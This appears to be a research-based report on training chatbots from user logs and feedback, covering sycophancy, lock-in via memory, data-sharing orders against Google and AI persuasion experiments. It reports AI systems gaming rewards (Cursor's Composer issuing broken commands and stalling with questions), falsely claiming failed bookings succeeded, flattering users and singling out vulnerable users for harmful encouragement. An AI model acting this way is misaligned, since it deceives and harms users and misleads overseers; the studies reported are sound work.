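Training on praise and criticism alone had almost no effect on the easy test and made the model worse on the hard one. Showing the stronger model what the user had complained about improved the results on short questions but worsened them on long ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that the training taught the model to guess at unspoken wishes, although the WildBench requests already state what the user wants. The other model, Mistral-7B, improved with training on praise and criticism from the WildChat logs, but it improved far more by copying the stronger model's answers to random messages.

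This is weaker evidence against the value of logs than it appears. The software that searched for feedback correctly labelled only 55% of messages as praise, complaint or neither when tested on whole conversations, so the training data were noisy. A company at the frontier also has no stronger competitor to copy, so it needs another source of corrections.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a model keeps learning from its users. Each day, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped for simulated users in WebShop, an imitation online store. Each night, it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. Kongsilp ran 127 trials, which lasted up to a year.

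When the store's own records were used to judge whether the model had made the right purchase, its exam score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Kongsilp then used a separate small model to judge from users' reactions instead. In two of five trials, the score came close to the same level by day 14. In the other three, it collapsed after the first night because the model had trained on one to three failures for which a polite user had thanked it. One shopper, for whom the model had bought nothing, ended with "thank you so much for trying to help me!"

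A stricter reader, which learned only when the user gave a clear verdict on the result, kept four of five trials close to the best score for two weeks. By day 60 those four had dropped to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when learning depended on the true outcome, but Kongsilp could not establish whether having fewer attempts to learn from caused the decline.

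Reading the user correctly does not help if the user is mistaken. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the system had changed their booking, and 80% of the attempts the model learned from were failures that the customer had sincerely thanked it for. A larger version of the model went from completing 23% of exam tasks to 4%. Training on the true outcome also lowered its score, to 13%, so bad training examples were not the only problem. Across 97 of the shopping trials, models trained on a higher share of failures tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). This is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed can only produce failures. The models were also tiny and the users simulated, and most of what the models learned or forgot was how to complete a purchase.

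The most encouraging results come from programming, where users can check the work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model directly on how programmers respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor says that after similar training, its earlier autocomplete model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

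Composer still learned to exploit its reward. Cursor at first threw away examples in which the model had issued a broken command, so the model learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward. A programmer who deletes bad code gives a developer much better information than a lonely person who presses thumbs-up, and most chatbot conversations contain no signal comparable to the deleted code.

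### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI gave users' approval a larger role in the spring of 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model agree with people far too readily. The new version confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this sycophancy, which covers both flattery and agreement with things that are wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear enough that OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

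The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, and it changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It called its diagnosis preliminary and gave no measurements, so how much the thumbs data contributed is unknown.

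The checks before release should have caught the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the A/B test showed that the people who tried the new version liked it, so OpenAI launched it. An A/B test based on users' ratings and habits is poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because a model that flatters people will tend to do well on it.

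OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B results are good. It continued to train on user feedback.

### Models that singled out vulnerable users

Some months before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far training on approval could change a model's behavior. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

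The researchers used four kinds of conversation. In the first, a person discussed a problem such as drug use with a chatbot acting as a therapist. In the second, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. In the third, the user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking for the first time, and in the fourth, about politics.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The "therapist" encouraged people who wanted to hear that their drug use was fine, and the booking assistant said bookings had succeeded when they had not. When asked about smoking and similar risks, the model left out the drawbacks and made users more likely to go ahead. On politics, it agreed with any view, however extreme.

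At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. The researchers therefore reran the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users and a small minority described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Only this minority gave high ratings for harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else proper advice. In one comparison, the researchers changed only the description of the user's character, and the same model gave opposite advice.

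A user's record makes approval more dangerous as a training target. A paid annotator usually judges a stranger's conversation, and the model has no information about the annotator, so it can only exploit weaknesses that most people share. A user rates the replies and also writes the text that reveals which replies will earn approval.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm. Having GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, remove harmful conversations before training helped with the therapist. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking people out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York, and this behavior would be harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the damage, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained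 model scored the same as the original.

No real people took part in the experiment. The researchers chose ratings that would reward bad behaviour, and in the smoking scenario they made the harmful choice turn out well for the user, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Their description of gullible users also made those users easier to identify, although they report that the results hold without it. The experiment shows what the training method will do if a small minority of users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would do so.

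### Evidence from real conversations

Anthropic has since looked for signs of this in its own logs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automatic tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that were not really their own. The most common severe form, a distorted picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. With hundreds of millions of users, that rate would still affect many people.

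In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those flagged as moderately or severely risky received more thumbs-ups than average. In about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted for a partner or relative, and many regretted it immediately. A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have counted as a success despite that regret. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and the study cannot establish that training on them caused any harm. Williams and colleagues had to assume in their simulation that some real users reward replies that are bad for them. Sharma and colleagues' study supports that assumption, which Anthropic could check only because it had the conversations.

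*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the mathematical condition under which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general name for the kind of training described above, makes flattery worse. Sycophancy grows if flattering replies are more common among a model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers overall. Suppose that 30 of a model's 100 possible replies agree with a user's mistake. Training towards the ten best-scoring replies will increase agreement if five of them agree, and reduce it if only two do.

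Whether real preferences meet this condition depends on whose they are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three collections of human choices between replies. In all three, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points among paid crowdworkers, 8.6 among users of the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a sample of people across five countries. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that were true.

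The researchers conclude that human feedback is a weaker cause of flattery than many assume, but one of their results suggests otherwise for companies that learn from their users. When people made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's volunteers favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the crowdworkers and −2.3 for the international sample. Of the three groups, the volunteers are the most like the people who press thumbs-up in ChatGPT.

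Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of flattery. The first is the written criteria that companies increasingly have a language model use to grade replies. When the researchers trained a small model with criteria stressing values such as empathy and supportiveness, it agreed wrongly 2.95 percentage points more often than with criteria that played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised wrongful agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. The second source had the largest effect and required no training. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 finished models. A chatbot's memory supplies similar information, so a company that never trained on conversations could still make its chatbot more flattering by letting it remember them.

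## Whether logs keep rivals behind and users from leaving

Meta had plenty of old and recent conversations to train on. A competitor may have few of either. If that shortage keeps the competitor permanently behind, a large stock of logs protects the company that holds it from competition. Logs could also help a company keep its users, if its chatbot becomes so familiar with a user's work and worries that the user won't start over with another one.

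The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright separate these effects in their work on data-enabled learning, in which products improve as customers use them. In across-user learning, a company uses everyone's data to improve the product for all users, as when one person's report of a scam to a spam filter protects everybody. In within-user learning, the product improves only for the person using it, as when a thermostat adjusts to one household's habits. Training on logs is mostly across-user learning and memory is within-user learning, and a company can have a lot of one but little of the other.

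### How much a bigger pile of logs is worth

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, describe a loop in which more users produce more data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. They conclude that a leading company has no reason to share its data. The loop weakens if extra data improves the model only slightly, or if a rival can reach the same quality without that data. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a firm's lead depends on the shape of its learning curve, how much data each firm starts with, and what customers expect, since people who think a service will win may join it before it is any better.

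Most machine learning models improve quickly with the first examples and more slowly after that. Suppose a chatbot's error rate is proportional to n^−0.1, where n is the number of useful logs, and the chatbot of a company with one unit of logs makes 20 errors in every 100 answers. These numbers are invented, but curves of this form are common.

| Logs, compared with the smallest company | Errors per 100 answers | Errors removed by the last tenfold increase |
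|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | – |
| 10 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

Each tenfold increase in logs cuts errors by about 21%, because 10^−0.1 is 0.79. Halving the errors takes about a thousand times as many logs. A service with 1.2 billion weekly users cannot grow tenfold, so it has little left to gain from adding users. A rival with 120 million users would make about 26% more errors if it trained in the same way. That difference could matter a lot for tax advice and hardly at all for a bedtime story. But the rival could close the gap with one improvement in method that cut its errors by about a fifth.

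Real logs would depart from this curve in both directions. Meta discarded near-duplicates before training, so ten times as many conversations gave it much less than ten times as much useful material. But a bigger service has an advantage with unusual requests, because it may see a question about the tax treatment of beehives every week while a small rival never sees one.

Logs also lose value with age, as Meta found, so stored conversations protect a leading developer less than new ones do. A challenger that wins users could therefore catch up in months.

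### The order to share Google's search data

The nearest legal precedent comes from search engines, which learn from user behaviour such as clicks on results. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal trial court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. It had paid companies such as Apple and Mozilla tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine on their phones and browsers. *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (Cooper, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) summarises Mehta's finding that these default positions gave Google access to user data that no rival had, which raised the barriers to entry even higher. He therefore accepted that data can entrench a leader, although Google had also paid for the default positions that brought it users.

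A year later Mehta chose the remedies. OpenAI executives had appeared at the hearings, according to Fortune (2025). Mehta declined to break Google up or ban the payments, but he barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its data with "qualified competitors". These competitors would receive parts of its search index (its database of web pages) and records of how people interact with search results, but not its advertising data. The judgment runs for six years, according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising.

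Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May, a Technical Committee recommends which companies should qualify to receive Google's user data and how often Google must disclose it. To qualify, a company needs a plan to invest and compete in Google's markets. Google asked to see everything the committee considered, but Judge Mehta refused because he feared rivals would then tell the committee less.

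Google also asked Mehta to suspend the sharing while it appealed. He refused in May 2026 because sharing was still months away and nobody had "any concrete point of reference for the harms" (quoted in MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google may try again once a competitor is lined up for access (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026). Google objects in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that sharing would put Americans' privacy at risk and discourage competitors from building their own products.

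The U.S. Department of Justice defends the data-sharing order and appeals against Mehta's refusal to ban the payments in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google has told Mehta that the government's plans for carrying out the remedies go beyond what he ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

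The European Commission issued a similar order in July 2026. Google must begin sharing anonymised search data with rivals by January 2027 (AP, *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android*, 2026). The recipients include chatbots that search the web (Southern, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, 2026). They will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost (Rijo, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, 2026). The Commission refused to let Google leave out more than 90% of unique queries. This makes the data more valuable, because a small search engine already sees the common queries and needs help with the rare ones.

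Google challenged the European order in court on 29 September and asked the judges to suspend it (The News International, 2026, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*). Recipients of the search data will have to pass external audits, but DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google on privacy, has complained that nobody will check the costs and filters that Google reports for itself (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

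Cooper and colleagues doubt that shared data will be enough in the American case. A new search engine also has to reach people, and Google can outbid any newcomer for the default position because a monopolist earns more from it. They propose letting Google pay for that position on only a fraction of devices. If they are right, data was only part of Google's advantage, and a chatbot company's place on people's phones may protect it more than its logs do. Google may still pay phone makers to feature Gemini.

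Neither order requires a chatbot company to share conversations, and OpenAI stands to receive Google's data under the European order. Having far more logs than its rivals would not by itself give an American court grounds to make OpenAI share ChatGPT's, because Mehta's remedies rest on a finding that Google broke the law. Google's privacy objection would also be stronger for chats, which usually contain more context than searches.

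### Catching up without the logs

A rival can get some of the benefit of a leader's logs through distillation, which means sending many prompts to the leader's model and training its own model to imitate the replies. Feedback from paid annotators and users' thumbs-downs has already shaped those replies, so the rival doesn't need to collect the same feedback.

In March 2023, Stanford researchers had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500, and trained a small Meta model on them. In their own blind comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, did about as well as the OpenAI model. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley soon trained imitation models that picked up ChatGPT's confident style and that human raters liked. On stricter tests, though, these models had closed little of the gap with ChatGPT in factual accuracy.

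Distillation has other limits. Like many AI companies, OpenAI forbids customers to use its outputs to build competing models, although it can be hard to tell a copier from an ordinary heavy user. Imitation also tends to leave a company just behind the one it imitates. The copier still needs realistic prompts too, and these have to come from its own users or somebody else's logs. In Liu, Zhang and Choi's experiments, for example, the stronger model answered messages from public logs of real conversations.

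The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed ones by months. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and R1 came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. At the time, DeepSeek had far fewer users than ChatGPT. The small gap suggests that billions of conversations don't give a company a decisive lead.

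This evidence does not isolate the effect of logs, however. The Chinese companies behind many open-weight models have large numbers of users of their own. Developers also need users least in mathematics and programming, because software can check the answers. Users' conversations might help more with tact, interpreting ambiguous requests, or rare topics, which the usual tests measure badly. A lead of a few months may also be worth a great deal of money.

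*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) suggests why some logs might protect a company for longer than others. In its economic model, AI makes producing work cheap while checking it stays expensive, so the advantage moves to companies with data that people have verified. The paper does not test this theory on chat logs, but the theory fits the difference in quality between the feedback Cursor gets from programmers and the feedback Meta gets from casual chat. On this view, a large archive of finished work that customers have accepted or rejected would be harder to replace than a much larger archive of chat.

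### Memory as a reason to stay

Competitors can copy a model's answers to general questions, but they can't get ChatGPT's stored memories of a user such as Dana unless Dana helps them. Dorri and Zwick, of the University of California, Riverside, think such records give companies a distinct kind of power. Their 2025 paper, *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, defines it as an imbalance that arises when one party can record, keep, retrieve and combine the shared history of a relationship far better than the other, and can choose how to use it. Unlike a trade secret, this information was once available to both sides, because Dana took part in every conversation but has forgotten most of them.

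Their paper describes four ways in which a company's better memory gives it power over a customer. The company can choose which past episodes to bring up. It can control the account of what happened, for example by quoting old chats to a customer who disputes a decision and has no record of their own. The customer can come to depend on the stored history. And the company gradually learns the customer's weak points. Of these, only dependence on the stored history makes it harder for the customer to leave.

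Dorri and Zwick's argument is conceptual, with propositions for others to test but no measurements. It also assumes that customers cannot reconstruct the history without the AI's help, but ChatGPT users can scroll through their chats or export them. They therefore have a better record of these conversations than of most conversations with a bank or a friend. Dorri and Zwick expect less harm where people can inspect and delete what a system stores, and where the law enforces portability.

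Mario Brcic, of the University of Zagreb, makes a stronger claim about dependence in *The Memory Wars* (2025). Brcic argues that an assistant's value to a user grows more than proportionally with the depth of its memory, so that switching comes to feel like a "cognitive amputation". The argument draws on a rule of thumb that a telephone network's value is supposed to grow with the number of possible connections between its members. Ten facts about Dana can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, but most of the pairs are of little use, such as a sister's name and a preferred spreadsheet layout. A new assistant may also learn the basic facts quickly, as Zaman and Garimella's model did.

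The essay's evidence is mostly Brcic's own experience of preferring the assistant with the longest shared history. Brcic suggests measuring the effect by timing how long people take to become as productive on a new service as they were on the old one, and by comparing how many users stay when a service has memory and when it doesn't.

Memory locks users in only to the extent that it takes time to rebuild, and competitors can shorten that time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that memory saves Dana ten minutes a week and that a new assistant would take 12 weeks to learn as much, improving steadily. Dana would lose about 60 minutes in total by switching. If the new assistant were otherwise good enough to save five extra minutes a week, it would make up for that loss in 12 weeks. This calculation leaves out attachment to a familiar personality, which may be what keeps some people from leaving.

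### What the import tools carry across

In March 2026 two competitors tried to get users to bring their memories over from other chatbots. Anthropic had an import feature by 1 March. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it was only a prompt for users to paste into their old chatbot, and he reproduced the text. With it, users tell the chatbot to list every stored memory and anything else it has learned about them from past conversations, without summarising or leaving anything out.

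The user pastes the reply into a box in Claude's settings, and Claude stores the key information as separate entries that the user can review. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may leave out personal details unrelated to work. If Dana moved to Claude, the note about being a bookkeeper would probably transfer more easily than the one about the biopsy. Users can also export memories from Claude by asking it to write them out word for word.

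Google followed on 26 March. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) describes a similar prompt for Gemini and an option to upload a ZIP file of the whole chat history from another service. Users can then search their old conversations and continue them in Gemini. At launch Google did not offer the tools to business accounts, to under-18s, or to anyone in the European Economic Area, Britain or Switzerland, so Dana could not have used them from Leeds.

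MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground* interprets the tools as an attempt to overcome users' inertia as models become more alike. ChatGPT's rivals have the most to gain from making it easy for its users to leave. Gemini may be harder to leave than the prompt suggests, because with permission it also draws on a person's Gmail, Photos and Search history. A user who switches could copy what Gemini remembers, but the new assistant would need its own access to those other sources.

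The tools may not transfer everything the old chatbot remembers, because the prompt relies on the chatbot to describe its own memory accurately. OpenAI acknowledges that even the summary it shows users may be incomplete. Ratings, safety scores and advertising data stay with the old company, as does anything its models learned from the chats in training. Neither Anthropic's help page nor Google's announcement reports how much of an assistant's usefulness carries over.

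Importing also copies the data, so unless Dana separately deletes the chats and memories in ChatGPT, two companies will have the information about the hospital letter. Either could use it or receive a demand for it. Import tools make it easier for users to leave a company, but they also increase the number of companies that have users' sensitive information.

### How freely people move

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) conclude in *Beyond Benchmarks* that chatbots are interchangeable utilities with negligible switching costs. Their survey ran in late 2025, before the import tools existed, and collected 388 responses, mostly from online communities interested in technology. Of 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months, and 52.9% had used three or more. The average was 2.83 chatbots per user.

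The sample limits what we can conclude about Dana from these figures. Software developers made up 28% of the respondents whose occupation was known, and about 80% used AI chat daily. People like this are the most likely to try several services. The survey also didn't measure how hard it was for anyone to leave a service. A person can use Gemini at work, try Claude twice, and still keep every personal conversation in ChatGPT because its answers draw on earlier ones.

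The respondents reported 49 switches to Claude, Gemini, Grok or Mistral as their main chatbot, 40 of them from ChatGPT. ChatGPT was the most common starting point, so this doesn't mean that its users were unusually unhappy. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. This suggests that habit matters, but the gap could also exist because people who disliked their first chatbot had already switched.

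Public user totals show no sign of a mass departure from ChatGPT in early 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about 300 million between February and December, while Gemini's monthly users rose to more than a billion from the 750 million that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in March. These are net figures, so ten million or a hundred million people could have left ChatGPT while its total still rose by 300 million, as long as enough others joined. The totals also count someone who tries Gemini and keeps using ChatGPT as a user of both. A reliable estimate of lock-in would require following the same people over time and comparing those who had memory switched on with those who did not.

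### What European law lets a user take

An import prompt works only while the old company allows its chatbot to answer it. European law gives users a more reliable way to move their data. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company "in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" (quoted in Wang and colleagues) and to pass it to another company. Britain kept this right after leaving the European Union, so Dana has it. The right applies only to automated processing, and only where the company's legal basis for the processing is the person's consent or a contract with them.

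The word "provided" is ambiguous. In guidelines finished in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities read it fairly broadly. They included data that a company records by observing someone, such as a history of what the person did on a service, but excluded what the company infers or derives from that data, since the company produced it itself. Dana's record would divide roughly as follows.

| Part of the record | Where it came from | Covered by the portability right? |
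|---|---|---|
| Prompts and the photograph of the letter | Dana supplied them | Yes |
| Times of use, the thumbs-down | OpenAI recorded what Dana did | Yes, on the authorities' reading |
| ChatGPT's replies | The model wrote them in response to Dana | Unclear |
| The note "waiting for biopsy result, worried about job" | Software derived it from the chat | Arguably not |
| A safety filter's score | Software calculated it | Arguably not |

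The note is a difficult case. One could argue that it only shortens what Dana typed, and so does not become the company's own data. A memory that Dana had asked ChatGPT to save would be easier to describe as data Dana provided. But "worried about job" is a judgement that Dana may never have expressed, and software made it by combining several messages. Dana might obtain a copy through the separate right to see one's data, but that right does not require a format that another chatbot could load. The notes are also the part of the record that would be most useful to a new assistant, because they already reduce a long history to a few lines.

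Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025), in *Data Portability Revisited*, argue that the European rules still serve the companies that hold data better than the people it describes. They propose that people keep their data in a secure space of their own. One of them, Paulius Jurcys, co-founded Prifina, which works on tools for personal data, so the proposal is close to his company's business.

Wang and colleagues tried a small version of the idea. Fifteen people downloaded their records from Amazon and Google and gave them, with sensitive details removed or obscured, to an AI agent on their own computers. The agent had to rank products so that those the person bought over the next three months came near the top. Using Amazon data alone, it placed at least one real purchase in its top five in 86.6% of cases, and adding the Google data raised this to 90.0%. The researchers call the gain statistically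 significant. But the 351 cases came from only 15 people, and cases from the same person are likely to resemble each other, so they provide weaker evidence than 351 independent cases would.

The experiment used shopping and search records, which nobody has to reconstruct from a chatbot's notes. A chatbot user can download the transcript and have a new assistant derive its own notes from it, so the legal exclusion of inferred data is less of an obstacle than it would have been a few years ago. The copied prompt goes further than Article 20 in one respect, because it covers what the old assistant has inferred about the user as well as what the user said. OpenAI could instruct ChatGPT to decline such requests at any time, and on the authorities' reading, Article 20 would not oblige it to hand over the inferred notes in another form.

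## How much logs add to the power to persuade and sell

European law may leave a note such as "waiting for biopsy result, worried about job" in OpenAI's hands, and that note would interest a company that sells insurance. Suppose an insurer paid a chatbot company to sell Dana a policy that replaces lost wages during illness. (A policy bought that late might well exclude the illness, so the sale could leave Dana worse off.)

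Stored conversations could help with the sale in three ways. The chatbot could tailor its argument to Dana, for example by bringing up the biopsy or the manager. The company could train the model on earlier sales conversations so that it learns which arguments worked on other customers. The company could also make the offer right when Dana mentions sick pay.

To measure how much the logs help, researchers have to compare a chatbot that has them with the same chatbot without them. Many experiments instead compare a chatbot with a human persuader or with no conversation, which can make personal data look more powerful than it is.

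### Tailoring arguments to one person

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest test of tailoring. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a chosen side of one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved people by about 9 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original effect.

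The researchers gave the models personal information in three ways. First, they added the participant's starting opinion, and a written explanation of it, to the model's instructions. Second, they fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. Third, they gave a reward model the same personal information to help it pick the most persuasive reply. On average across the three methods, personal information added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

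Other changes to the models had larger effects.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Extra points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information, average of three methods | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Reward model picks the reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
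| Reward model picks the reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.50 | about 40% |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. These are best cases, whereas the 0.43 points for personal information is an average. The best case for personal information is below 1 point, or roughly 12%. Comparing best cases narrows the gap but doesn't change the ranking. For commercial models, the reward model added little more than personal information did.

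An earlier experiment seemed to contradict this. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a social or political question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than participants who debated a human without them.

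Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If even odds of 1 rise by 81.2%, they become 1.812, and the chance rises from 50% to 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%. The informed GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive.

The 81.2% therefore combines the benefit of the personal facts with any advantage GPT-4 has over an ordinary person. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. The relevant comparison for logs is between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, but the calculation contained an error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected in *Author Correction* in September 2026. The corrected odds were 48.7% higher with the facts than without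 them, with a margin of error from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The researchers now say that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation helped.

That correction removes most of the apparent conflict. The debate experiment had only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, too few to detect a benefit as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured. If the benefit in the debates really was larger, the format might explain why. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left little room for evidence. Under that limit, a debater may gain more from knowing which argument suits the listener. The participants also had to argue for an assigned side, which tended to harden their opinions in every condition except the one with an informed GPT-4.

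Smaller experiments have also had mixed results. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Participants decided whether to approve the budget recommended by a group of experts, then talked to an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, that argued against the experts. For some participants, the assistant announced that it would explain things in terms of their job, studies or hobbies, so a nurse might have read a comparison of flood sensors to patient monitors. This tailoring made the assistant less persuasive. A warm tone did too, though an assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as one that was neither. In every version, most people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The assistant was already so persuasive that tailoring could perhaps add little,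 and announcing the tailoring may have seemed contrived.

Yazan and colleagues also describe how a missing comparison group can mislead. In three political experiments by another team, tailoring looked like the most effective strategy. The team then ran a fourth experiment in which some people received untailored answers, and found no significant difference between tailored and untailored answers.

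Tailoring can also backfire when it targets the wrong traits. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people charity appeals adapted to their age, gender, politics and religiosity, and let them donate part of a ten-cent bonus. Correct tailoring helped in the second of two experiments. In the first, appeals tailored to the wrong traits did worse. A company that guesses personal traits from chats would sometimes guess wrong. Zaman and Garimella's model, for example, failed to identify half of the women.

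The evidence on commercial advertising is less direct. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Generated Ads* that when ads targeted a reader's personality, people liked those written by a language model about as much as those written by human experts. When the ads used general appeals, such as expert approval or a product's popularity, people preferred the model's ads 59.1% of the time. Both results compare AI with human writers, so they don't measure how much a tailored ad gains over a general one.

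None of these experiments gave a model anything like Dana's log. A list of age, party and hobbies leaves out her sleeplessness and the argument with her manager. Some psychologists think that richer traits, such as moral values, would make tailoring work better. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, came closer to testing a chatbot with memory. In it, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third group's started afresh every day.

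People noticed the personalisation, but it changed little. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by, at about the same rate. In a final task, people whose chatbot had a memory were no more likely to accept its impossible suggestions, but they accepted slightly more of its plausible ones. The number of personal disclosures per session also rose faster with memory, by about 0.25 a day compared with 0.16 without it. These last two results came from exploratory tests that were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so either could be due to chance. If the disclosure result holds up, memory would help a company collect the personal information that makes memory useful. The chatbot had no goal of its own to promote, so the trial is weak evidence of how well it could have sold anything.

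### Training a model on what worked

To train a model to persuade, a developer needs conversations and a record of whether each one changed the other person's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 such conversations with GPT-4o and used them to train a reward model that predicted, at each turn, how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted shift. The method resembles Meta's, described earlier, except that its target is change of opinion rather than annotators' preferences.

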